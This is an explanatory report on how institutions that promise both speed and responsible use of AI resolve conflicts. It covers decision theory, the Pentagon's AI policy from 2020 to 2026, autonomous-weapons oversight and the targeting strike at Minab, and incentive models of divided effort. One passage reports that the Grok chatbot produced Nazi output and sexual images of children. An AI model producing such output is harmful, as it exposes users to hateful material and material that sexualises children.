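# Speed and responsibility as equal goals: what happens in institutions that promise both for AI

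## What it means to hold two goals as equal

Many institutions that build or use artificial intelligence aim to get systems into use quickly and to do so responsibly, with enough testing and oversight that the systems do not hurt people. The US Defense Department paired these goals in its 2022 plans for military AI, and the leading AI companies make similar promises. Most of the time nobody has to choose between the two, but on particular days someone does.

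Suppose an army uses software that spots enemy drones by their radio signals. The enemy changes the signals, and within a week programmers have an update that recognizes the new ones. The commander wants to deploy it tonight. The tester asks for another month because the update sometimes mistakes friendly aircraft for hostile ones. Both can cite the army's policy, which promises both speed and responsibility.

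In this report, speed and responsibility are paired goals, meaning that an institution has formally adopted them together. They are equal (or co-equal) if no standing rule makes one yield to the other, and ranked if there is such a rule, for instance that an update waits whenever a tester objects. The tie-break rule is whatever settles the matter when people cannot meet both goals. It may be a written priority, an official's power to waive the test, a tester's veto, or a default, such as that the update goes out on Friday unless somebody stops it. Equal goals still involve a tie-break, because the update must either go out or wait. If no document explains the decision, it probably came down to the rank and stubbornness of the people in the room.

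Pressure here means a deadline, rival, war, emergency or political demand that makes delay harmful to the people who decide. If delay would seriously harm strangers but not the decision-makers, that harm does not count as pressure, however much it should matter to the decision-makers.

### One goal as a limit on the other

Instead of treating two goals as equal or ranking them, people can pursue one and treat the other as a limit. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* gives the standard example, from the 1930s and 1940s, of finding the foods that meet a person's daily nutritional needs at the lowest cost. The goal is to minimize cost, and the nutrients are constraints. A menu with too little iron is ruled out however cheap it is, and a menu with twice the necessary iron is rated no better than one with just enough. Anything left out of the constraints, such as taste, has no effect on the choice,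 so the cheapest menu may be close to inedible.

The economist and organizational theorist Herbert Simon argued in 1964 that most real decisions have to satisfy a whole series of demands, and that it is largely arbitrary which of them people call "the goal". The diet problem, for example, is usually to find the least expensive menu that is nourishing enough, but one could instead look for the most nourishing menu under five dollars a day. On this view, the limits an institution sets on speed and responsibility matter more than which of the two its mission statement puts first. A tight deadline and a loose test standard will produce hasty releases either way.

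Simon did see an important difference between goals that people use to come up with proposals and goals they use only to check them. In the drone case, the commander's staff work on ways to get the update out, and the tester sees the result at the end and can refuse it. If responsibility enters only as a check, nobody is trying to design a safer update. A commander who cannot meet the standard can also lower it, and the release will then count as meeting it.

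In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Edward Banfield made a related distinction between ends that people actively seek and ends they are not seeking but cannot sacrifice without loss. His example was a man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats.

### When speed and safety conflict, and when they don't

In the tester's 30-day month, 20 days go on waiting for a turn on the shared test range and for signatures. The other 10 leave time for two five-day rounds of testing. If the update contains 16 serious faults and each round finds half of those that remain, the two rounds bring the faults down to 8 and then to 4. Somebody now fixes the queue, which shortens the wait.

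| Plan | Days waiting | Days testing | Total days | Faults left (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The month as it stands | 20 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| No queue, three rounds | 0 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| No queue, four rounds | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| No queue, five rounds | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |

Every plan without the queue is faster and safer than the original month. A manager who reports both improvements is telling the truth, and the two goals did not conflict.

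Once the queue is gone, the two goals do conflict, because each further round takes five days and each round skipped leaves more faults in. *What is Strategy?*, by the Harvard business scholar Michael Porter (1996), describes the same change in manufacturing. In the 1980s, factories that copied Japanese methods of changing over their machines quickly cut costs and improved their products at once, and managers learned to dismiss trade-offs between cost and defects as false. Porter argued that a company can improve both only while it has wasted effort to remove, either because it starts far behind the best current practice or because new technology improves that practice. After that it has to choose. In Porter's example, Honda could find no way to build a cheaper car in 1995 except by skimping, and replaced the rear disk brakes on the American Civic with cheaper drum brakes.

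So early success at both goals is weak evidence about what comes later. It may only show how much waste there was.

The table also makes it hard to say what "equal" could mean once the waste is gone. The fourth round removes one fault for five days' delay, and the fifth removes half a fault for another five. Anyone who stops after four rounds is acting as if removing a fault were worth between five and ten days of delay. Every release date implies a trade-off like this, even if nobody has written it down or thought about it, and a policy that treats both goals as equal does not specify it.

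### One goal at a time

Institutions can go on for years without saying how much of one goal they would give up for the other. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, gives the classic explanation. It describes a firm as a shifting coalition of people who want different things and never fully agree. The members reach only a "quasi-resolution" of conflict, in which the firm's procedures "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension".

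The most important procedure here is sequential attention, in which managers work on whichever goal is in trouble until results reach the level they aspire to, then move on to the next. The general demands faster releases in spring, then more tests in autumn after an accident. Over the year each goal has had its own speeches and budget line, and both look equal on paper, though no one has had to compare them.

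Goals described as equal are usually ranked in practice. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, cites work by the management scholar Henrich Greve and others who found that poor results on a lower-priority goal prompted action only when the higher-priority goal was going well. In Greve's account, which draws on Simon's, people who take goals in turn treat them as limits to satisfy in order of priority. This saves effort and avoids quarrels but may lead to a worse decision. The review also notes a weakness in this research, which mostly assumes that the order of priority is stable and undisputed. Taking goals in turn avoids coordination problems only when the work can be divided into separate parts, and a decision to release tonight cannot be divided.

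Cyert and March also attributed the peace between competing goals to slack, meaning money, staff and time beyond what the work strictly needs. Slack lets projects that serve different goals coexist because they don't have to compete for the same engineers. In a budget, it can look identical to what Porter called waste. An efficiency team would see an idle second test range as waste, but the range also lets testers run another round without delaying anyone. An institution that makes deep cuts to gain speed may have to choose between speed and responsibility sooner.

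When two goals conflict, which one people act on depends partly on what they fear. Greve and Vibha Gaba studied what airlines did after an accident that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased aircraft sales by 55 percent after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29 percent. The less profitable airlines reacted more strongly even though replacing a distrusted model is expensive, since the airline sells at a discount and buys at a premium. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, the researchers attribute this to managers reacting more strongly to the goal they see as vital to the firm's survival, and a struggling airline might not survive a second crash.

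*Content and process* also covers a study by Rowley and colleagues (2016) of firms that outside raters scored on the quality of their governance. Firms with both poor profits and a poor score were the least likely to adopt the practices that the raters reward. Financial trouble went with more attention to safety in the other study, where a failure could put the company out of business, but with less attention to good conduct in this one, where failure meant a poor score. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests asking whether people who promise responsibility think they could survive breaking that promise.

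The airline result also has limits, since selling aircraft is not the same as flying safely. INSEAD Knowledge reports good evidence that safety records decline when an airline's margins are low, and managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cuts they suspect elsewhere. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that accident risk was highest when airlines were very close to their financial targets and fell as their results moved further above or below them. A plausible reason is that a small saving on safety matters most to a manager who is just short of the target.

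### The case against waiting

The strongest argument for speed is that delay hurts people as well as the institution, so waiting can be the irresponsible choice.

In the drone example, suppose that the old software cannot detect the new signals, which leads to two casualties a month that the update would prevent. Suppose also that each fault left in the update has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident with four casualties, or 0.4 expected casualties per fault. Then the 20 days in the queue lead to about 1.3 casualties and prevent none. Each five-day round of testing adds a third of a casualty through delay. The fourth round is worth running because it removes one fault and so prevents 0.4 casualties. The fifth removes half a fault and prevents only 0.2, so a tester who insists on it out of caution increases the expected casualties.

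People tend to miss this because the victims of a faulty release are more visible than the victims of a late one. The people a faulty release hurts can be named, and so can whoever approved it. Harm that an earlier release would have prevented is mostly blamed on the enemy or the disease, which is why the argument had such force over pandemic vaccines. Release also exposes some faults that no amount of testing on a range would find, a benefit the calculations above leave out.

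This calculation has several problems. It assumes that the update works, which is a good part of what testing is meant to find out. Banfield's definition of a rational decision requires the decision-maker to list every possible action and identify all the consequences of each, and he concluded that no choice is ever perfectly rational. In practice, the estimates tend to come from whoever wants the release. The update may also benefit soldiers on the ground while its faults endanger friendly pilots. The case for trying an update is strong if the army can withdraw a bad one within the hour, but much weaker if the software launches missiles, because a launch can't be undone. Finally, if the army is hurrying because of a rival, the rival has the same reason to hurry. If both skip a round of testing, they can end up with no advantage over each other and more faults in their software.

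Waiting does harm, so a tester who asks for a month of testing should estimate the harm from the delay, and a commander who refuses should estimate the harm from the faults. A commander who waives the test without estimating either can't justify the decision by citing the harm of delay.

### When a safeguard has held

To find out what a promise of equal goals meant in practice, one needs to know what pressure the institution faced, which goal gave way, and whether any safeguard held. Nearly every institution can point to safeguards, so a safeguard counts as having held only if it delayed, changed or stopped a release that someone with power wanted.

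If the tester's report leads the army to ship the update with automatic firing switched off, the safeguard worked, because it changed the release. If the commander reads the report and still ships everything tonight, the safeguard failed, even though the staff followed every step of the procedure. A month's delay caused by a late supplier doesn't show that a safeguard worked, and cancelling a project that no one senior cared about is only weak evidence that an institution's safeguards work.

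This test shows whether a safeguard has power but not whether that power is used wisely, so a tester who forces a needless fifth round of testing passes. It also cannot tell us whether a safeguard that has never stopped anything is useless or so well respected that nobody brings it a bad release.

The public record contains far more failures than successful refusals. After a release goes wrong, investigators collect the emails, question witnesses and publish a report, but when a tester informally talks a commander out of a release, there is no accident and no file. Many of the refusals that do get recorded are reported by the institution that wants credit for them. Careful research can have the same bias. Gaba and Greve measured how airlines reacted after accidents, so an airline that retired a doubtful model before any accident would not appear as one that reacted.

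Outcomes are also misleading. The update with four faults left in it, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident, will cause no accident about two times in three. The commander who skipped the last two rounds of testing then has a clean record and can credit boldness for it. The commander who ran all four rounds still has a one-in-ten chance of an accident, which would be followed by an inquiry. Telling the two apart requires looking at what each knew on the day of release, and whether anyone with the power to refuse had time to examine the update.

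## Written principles and the rule for conflicts: the Pentagon's AI policy, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2026 the US Defense Department issued several documents on how to combine speed and responsibility in military AI. Until 2025 its leaders told staff that the two goals supported each other, and gave no rule for resolving conflicts between them. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, defense secretary under President Trump, issued a rule that favored speed. How much this changed in practice depends on how much the earlier documents could have stopped.

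### Trust as a reason to go faster

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, by its own account before any other military did. Under these principles, people stay answerable for what a system does (responsible), developers work to reduce unintended bias (equitable), staff can understand and audit how engineers built it (traceable), testers check its safety within a defined use (reliable), and operators can switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways (governable). None of the five addresses how soon a system should reach the troops.

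Speed entered the policy with the plans for carrying out the principles. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, reaffirmed the principles in a memo of 26 May 2021 and ordered a department-wide approach to what the Pentagon calls responsible AI. In June 2022 she signed a longer plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. In her foreword, quoted by the trade news site MeriTalk, she promised to advance responsible AI while "maintaining speed of capability deployment". She wrote that the framework would reduce uncertainty and hesitancy and that it "enables us to move faster".

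Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, went further, saying that "we don't believe that we need to choose between" advanced technology and lasting values. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which led the work, repeated the line in *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). In effect, Austin was denying that the department needed a rule for resolving conflicts between the two.

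The policy's reasoning is that trust speeds adoption. Soldiers won't use a tool if they doubt that it works, and program managers who are unsure what the rules allow wait for legal advice. Testing, training and clear lines of authority remove those doubts, so the tool spreads sooner. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's long-awaited 'Responsible AI' pathway highlights flexibility, 'trust'*, trust was the strategy's stated end state, and its drafters held that better technology alone would not produce it.

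This is surely right in part. If an officer spends three weeks finding out who may approve a piece of software, ending that search does not reduce safety. But the department can make this gain only once, as with clearing the queue for the test range.

The strategy called for "appropriate levels of trust", and for a poor system the appropriate level is low. Honest testing of a weak target-recognition program should lead pilots to use it less. Responsible practice should therefore speed up the adoption of good systems and slow the adoption of bad ones. That is a good reason for it, but it is not what Hicks promised in the foreword.

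The department offered little evidence that trust had sped anything up. CDAO's announcement of the pathway includes no example of a program that reached users sooner because of responsible AI work, and no comparison of how long programs took with and without it. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret, since well-run programs are probably more likely to volunteer for extra scrutiny, but someone could have tried. The claim may still be true, but Hicks asked staff to accept it because it was plausible, and it is just as plausible that extra procedures slow things down.

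### Sixty tasks and a voluntary toolkit

The pathway contained more than 60 "lines of effort", tasks that each had an office in charge and an estimated timeframe. CDAO was to build a repository of common AI uses and system designs that programs could reuse. CDAO and the department's research office were to send the White House a ranked list of gaps in research on responsible AI. Other offices were to find a way to track who in the department had AI skills and identify which skills were missing.

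The task most useful to testers was probably the one on contracts. CDAO was to write standard clauses giving the government independent testing of a vendor's AI, performance monitoring, and an immediate remedy if the department could not use the product in line with its ethical principles. Such clauses can stop a release because they give officials grounds to refuse delivery.

The strategy rejected "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements" because needs vary with the maturity of the technology and the setting. That is reasonable for a department that buys both payroll software and missiles. But when CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023, as the cornerstone of the pathway, it described the toolkit as "a voluntary process". A program manager with a deadline could skip it without asking for a waiver. The toolkit could hold up a release only if someone took its results to an official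 who could refuse the release, and CDAO's descriptions of the pathway and toolkit give no one that power.

It is hard to tell how much of the plan the department finished. CDAO's announcement of the toolkit gives the number of tasks but not how many were complete. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the department had still not defined and identified its AI workforce, which was part of the plan. There is also no clear public account of what became of the responsible AI specialists. In January 2026 Hegseth assigned CDAO, the office that had led them, a different job.

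### "Speed wins"

Hegseth had announced the direction in a November 2025 speech on how the Pentagon buys weapons. He told contractors that the department would accept more acquisition risk in order to lower operational risk. Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase disappoints or fails, and operational risk is the danger to troops who fight without the equipment. This trade makes sense when a failed purchase costs only money, but less sense for software that helps choose targets, because its faults also show up in operations.

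The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. In it, Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He wrote that staff had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether a model reliably does what people intend, and managers use it for whether all the offices concerned agree. He was telling staff either to tolerate models that sometimes misbehave or to act before everyone had signed off. Either way, the department now ranked speed above responsibility.

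The ranking is a poor guide to individual decisions. Even if Hegseth is right that slowness does more harm than faulty models across the whole force, the next five days of testing may still do more good than harm. A commander who applied the ranking to the drone update would cut the worthwhile fourth round of tests along with the queue.

Most of the memo consists of orders that put the ranking into practice.

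| Order | Who carries it out | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Put the newest commercial models into use | CDAO, with vendors | Within 30 days of public release |
| Measure deployment speed and cycle time on seven lead projects | CDAO | Reports every month |
| Waive non-statutory requirements that hold up AI work | A "Barrier Removal Board" under the research and engineering under secretary | Every month |
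| Set benchmarks for model "objectivity" | CDAO | 90 days, by 9 April 2026 |
| Put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services | The acquisition and sustainment under secretary | 180 days, by 8 July 2026 |

Hegseth also made the 30-day rule a primary criterion in future purchases, so a vendor that cannot meet it risks losing the business. He argued that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and an old model may indeed be easier to fool than a new one. But the rule also gives testers only a month to learn how the new model behaves on military tasks, which its maker may never have tried.

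As worded, the memo applies the same one-month period to every model, whatever its use. One of the seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, many of whom will presumably use them for office work, where a bad answer may waste a few hours. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

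Three days after the memo's date, Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would carry Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that Grok produced partisan and even Nazi output and would also generate sexual images of children.

The people whose job is to object also lost influence. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with the authorization to operate (ATO), an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. The Barrier Removal Board can remove requirements every month, but the memo creates no board that can add them. The memo includes speed metrics but no monthly count of faults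 or accidents. Hegseth wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and these orders create some of the pressure of a war, because officials who hold something up now face personal consequences.

In the passage that redefines responsible AI, Hegseth asked for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage limits that might rule out lawful military work. In 2022 "responsible AI" had mainly covered limits that the department set for itself, but the memo used it to reject limits set by suppliers. Hegseth did not mention the 2020 principles, and so did not cancel them, but he told CDAO, which had led the work on responsible AI, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. CDAO also had to measure speed and rank projects by it.

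### The argument for the ranking, and the reply

The department argues that a military slow to adopt AI will lose, because private companies set the pace of AI, rivals can use what those companies make, and a force with models "months or years old" will meet an enemy with newer ones. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump added that earlier administrations had imposed bureaucracy that kept good tools from troops while competitors deployed autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Defense One, though scornful of the January memo, agreed that Russia and China were speeding up their own use of AI.

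The push for speed also began before Hegseth. Defense One pointed out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had called for rapid adoption of commercial models, and that the new strategy differed mainly in setting out much more specific ways to achieve it.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made the critics' case on military grounds. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews of autonomous weapons risked friendly fire and civilian deaths in countries that host US forces. After such an accident, he argued, an ally might close its bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary who understood this could deliberately trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed that danger.

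His point undermines the simplest calculations about speed, which treat accidents as random. An enemy looking for a fault makes an accident more likely and triggers it when it will do the most damage. But the enemy also exploits the old system's weaknesses while the new one is being tested. A general ranking of speed over caution does not help decide when to field the new system, because that depends on the weapon and on whether anyone has looked for ways to fool it.

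### Anthropic's limits

The demand for contracts without usage limits soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

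Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations in court, with different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which the Pentagon had made in parallel under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

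Both sides had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but Anthropic is unelected, and a commander cannot plan around software whose supplier might object halfway through. On the other side, "lawful" is a weak requirement. Defense One interpreted the clause to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that covers military force in general. A lawful use can still rely on a model that is not good enough for the job.

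A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard when the customer can buy from another company. Anthropic could refuse to agree, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' models for the same purposes. Defense One had already reported that department staff would be getting Grok and Google's Gemini. The limits would bind the department only if every leading company insisted on them.

Trump's June memorandum made that less likely. It directs agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Under that policy, no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

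The same document also contains many paired goals. Trump promised to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI, and to streamline purchases while keeping "rigorous oversight". Agencies must ensure that systems are reliable and controllable, and defense and intelligence officials had 120 days to produce standard methods for testing them. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the document's language on civil liberties as lip service. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, rejected the label of deregulation in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He said the aim was to manage the government's dependence on AI that it does not own. If the government publishes the test methods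 and programs have to use them, they will show which view is closer to the truth.

### What the board could not waive

The Barrier Removal Board can set aside only non-statutory requirements. These include the department's own directives, as well as the 2020 principles, the pathway and the toolkit, which officials wrote and can drop. Congress wrote the rest, including the federal information security law behind ATOs, though many of the steps officials take under that law are policy. Congress also created the independent test office, which Hegseth could shrink but not abolish.

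In December 2025, a few weeks before the memo, Congress placed one AI safeguard outside the board's authority. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

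This is a duty to report, and the report can arrive after a weapon has been in use for a month. A larger gap is that the duty covers waivers of the directive "or any successor directive". If the department rewrites the policy to require less, it will need fewer waivers and have less to report.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban killer robots or require a person to approve every shot, though people often describe it in those ways. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. In January 2026,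 Defense One mistakenly called the standard "meaningful human control", which would leave commanders less discretion.

The directive requires rigorous checks of a weapon's hardware and software. Unless the weapon is exempt, any part of the department that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must also take it through a review by senior officials, which CSIS called incredibly rigorous. The deputy secretary may waive this review when military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

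The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. The revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help programs through the process. An official told the Department of Defense's news service that it was "a clarification, not a major change". Outside experts told Breaking Defense much the same, and thought the new version would guide weapons programs without limiting them much more. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to this, calling the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

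The public doesn't know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2023 a spokesperson told reporters that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department no more forthcoming. There are decent reasons to keep weapons secret, but the secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell a strict review from one that approves everything.

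Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Much of the public debate has been about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions without replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a much wider scope that would count software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of what fires the shot.

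The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that just recommends targets to a human officer can fall outside it, even if the officer has only seconds to consider each recommendation.

### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made targeting software an urgent issue. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

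The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is still unclear whether software put the school on a target list and how closely anyone checked.

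No public evidence links the strike to the January memo. Maven is years older than the memo, and militaries struck schools by mistake long before they had AI. An inquiry could settle some of this by showing when analysts last updated the file on the building, who raised the warnings, and how much time the approving officer had. The officer's time may be the most informative of these, given a thousand targets in a day.

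### Moving the standard into law

Congress has begun trying to write the directive's standard into law, so that no board or secretary can waive it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense act on 10 June, five days after Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft that would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase, and that commanders keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. In July Representative Don Beyer drafted a separate House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), to write human command responsibility into the law on the armed forces.

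The committee's draft would make the standard harder to remove, since a statute would outlast a change of secretary. But "appropriate" would be as vague in law as it is in the directive, and the department would still be the first to decide what it meant, so the standard would not become much harder to satisfy.

Meanwhile, the department is reorganizing to use these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the start of October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The deadline for the command's rulebook had passed three months earlier.

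## Pay and metrics: why the measured goal tends to win

Hegseth's memo requires officials to report deployment speed every month but not the number of faults, which suits a department that wants speed to take priority. Leaders who sincerely want both speed and safety can unintentionally favor speed too, if they pay people for speed and only hope for safety.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

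The management scholar Steven Kerr described this pattern in his 1975 paper *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. He observed that people find out what is rewarded and then do it, or "at least pretend to do" it, often neglecting what isn't rewarded. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research.

The measured goal can win without anyone being lazy or cynical. A professor who loves teaching still has to publish to keep the job. Similarly, an army that promotes programmers for the number of drone updates they field will get a lot of updates, whatever its policy on testing.

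Kerr called such organizations fouled up. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that many of them have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be sensible. For example, a hospital might pay surgeons per operation because it trusts their professional pride to maintain quality. That is reasonable if the payment is small enough that their pride still protects quality.

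### A model of divided effort

In 1991 two economists worked out when a bonus does more harm than good. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employee with several tasks and pay that rises in a straight line with measured results. For two tasks, pay is

w = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

where α is the fixed wage, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of each task (say, shipping and safety checks), and β₁ and β₂ are the bonuses per unit. Each measure reflects the effort that the employee puts in, plus some luck.

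In the simplest version, workers divide their effort between two tasks, and an hour on either is equally tiring. People also don't mind doing a certain amount of work, so someone on a fixed wage will put in a normal week and divide it however the boss asks.

Such a person will work on both tasks only if an extra hour on either one earns the same pay. If nobody can measure safety, the employer can't pay for it, so β₂ is zero. Then β₁ has to be zero too, because any bonus for shipping would draw every hour away from safety.

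Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily see whether the work finished on time but would struggle to measure courtesy or attention to detail. Penalties for lateness are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but rare in home remodelling. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract of the kind they study contains no bonus. Economists had usually explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of uncertain pay, but this result holds even for a builder who doesn't mind uncertain pay.

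### Forty hours

In the simple model, a bonus of one cent is enough to move the whole week into shipping. Most engineers are more conscientious than that. Suppose an engineer with a 40-hour week gets some satisfaction from checking for faults, worth $19 for the first hour each week, $18 for the second, and so on down to nothing for the twentieth. Suppose also that the employer's gain in dollars is 10 × shipping hours × checking hours, so unchecked updates are worth nothing.

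| Bonus | Hours shipping | Hours checking | Bonus paid | Employer's gain before pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $10 per hour of shipping | 30 | 10 | $300 | $3,000 |
| $15 per hour of shipping | 35 | 5 | $525 | $1,750 |
| $15 per hour of either | 20 | 20 | $600 | $4,000 |

The $15 shipping bonus costs the employer $525 a week and leads to a loss of $2,250. If the employer tracks only shipping, the bonus looks like a success because shipping is up 75 percent. The engineer still cares about safety but chooses shipping because it pays $15, while a fifteenth hour of checks would be worth $5.

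Equal bonuses restore the original split, but the employer now pays $600 a week for what it previously got for free. They make sense only if they increase the total amount of work, which they do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model but can't in a fixed 40-hour week. They also require someone to measure the checking.

Speed and safety do not always compete for hours, and the general model allows for this. If the second task is unmeasured and the employee does some of both, the best bonus on the first is

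β₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus more when the employee is more averse to risk (r) or luck plays a larger part in the measure (σ²).

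In the numerator, C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, and the bonus should be smaller, possibly even negative. When one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. For example, an engineer who writes automated tests can ship the next update sooner, so a bonus for shipping also encourages tests. A manager who wants to pay for speed therefore needs to know whether the safety work helps people ship or only takes up their time.

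Holmstrom and Milgrom also looked at what employers can do besides adjusting bonuses. Employers can restrict what people do, and they often do so where performance is hard to assess. An error budget, which stops new releases once a service has failed too often, is one such restriction, but it works only for failures that someone can count. Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another on a fixed wage. This protects the checker's time but gives the person who ships a financial reason to resent the checker.

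### Evidence from firms

The two economists pointed to patterns in real contracts. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees, who own the restaurant's future profits, paid the company at most a tenth of sales and kept the rest. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. This fits the theory, because a manager with a strong bonus on this year's sales could neglect the restaurant's long-term value. In electronics, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was the difficulty of measuring individual sales. Both patterns fit other explanations, and neither shows directly that a bonus caused anyone to neglect a task.

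Airlines are a harder case for Kerr, because a crash is at least as difficult to overlook as a financial loss. Gaba and Greve's *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), the source of the airline figures given earlier, combined data on passenger fleets worldwide with accident records. Among airlines with poor safety records, too, those with low profits were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft than those with higher profits, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when press coverage of their fleet was at its worst.

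So safety can attract money and attention without a bonus, at least when failures are public, easy to count and dangerous to the firm. Much safety work has none of these features, and newspapers don't report a mechanic's thorough inspection.

### When everyone wants everything

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, found that pursuing several goals at once causes trouble even if nobody has a bonus and everybody wants the same things. They simulated an organization with four departments and 24 yes-or-no decisions. Each decision affects every goal by a random amount, so a choice that helps one goal may hurt another. In each of 250 rounds, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if it helps at least one goal and hurts none.

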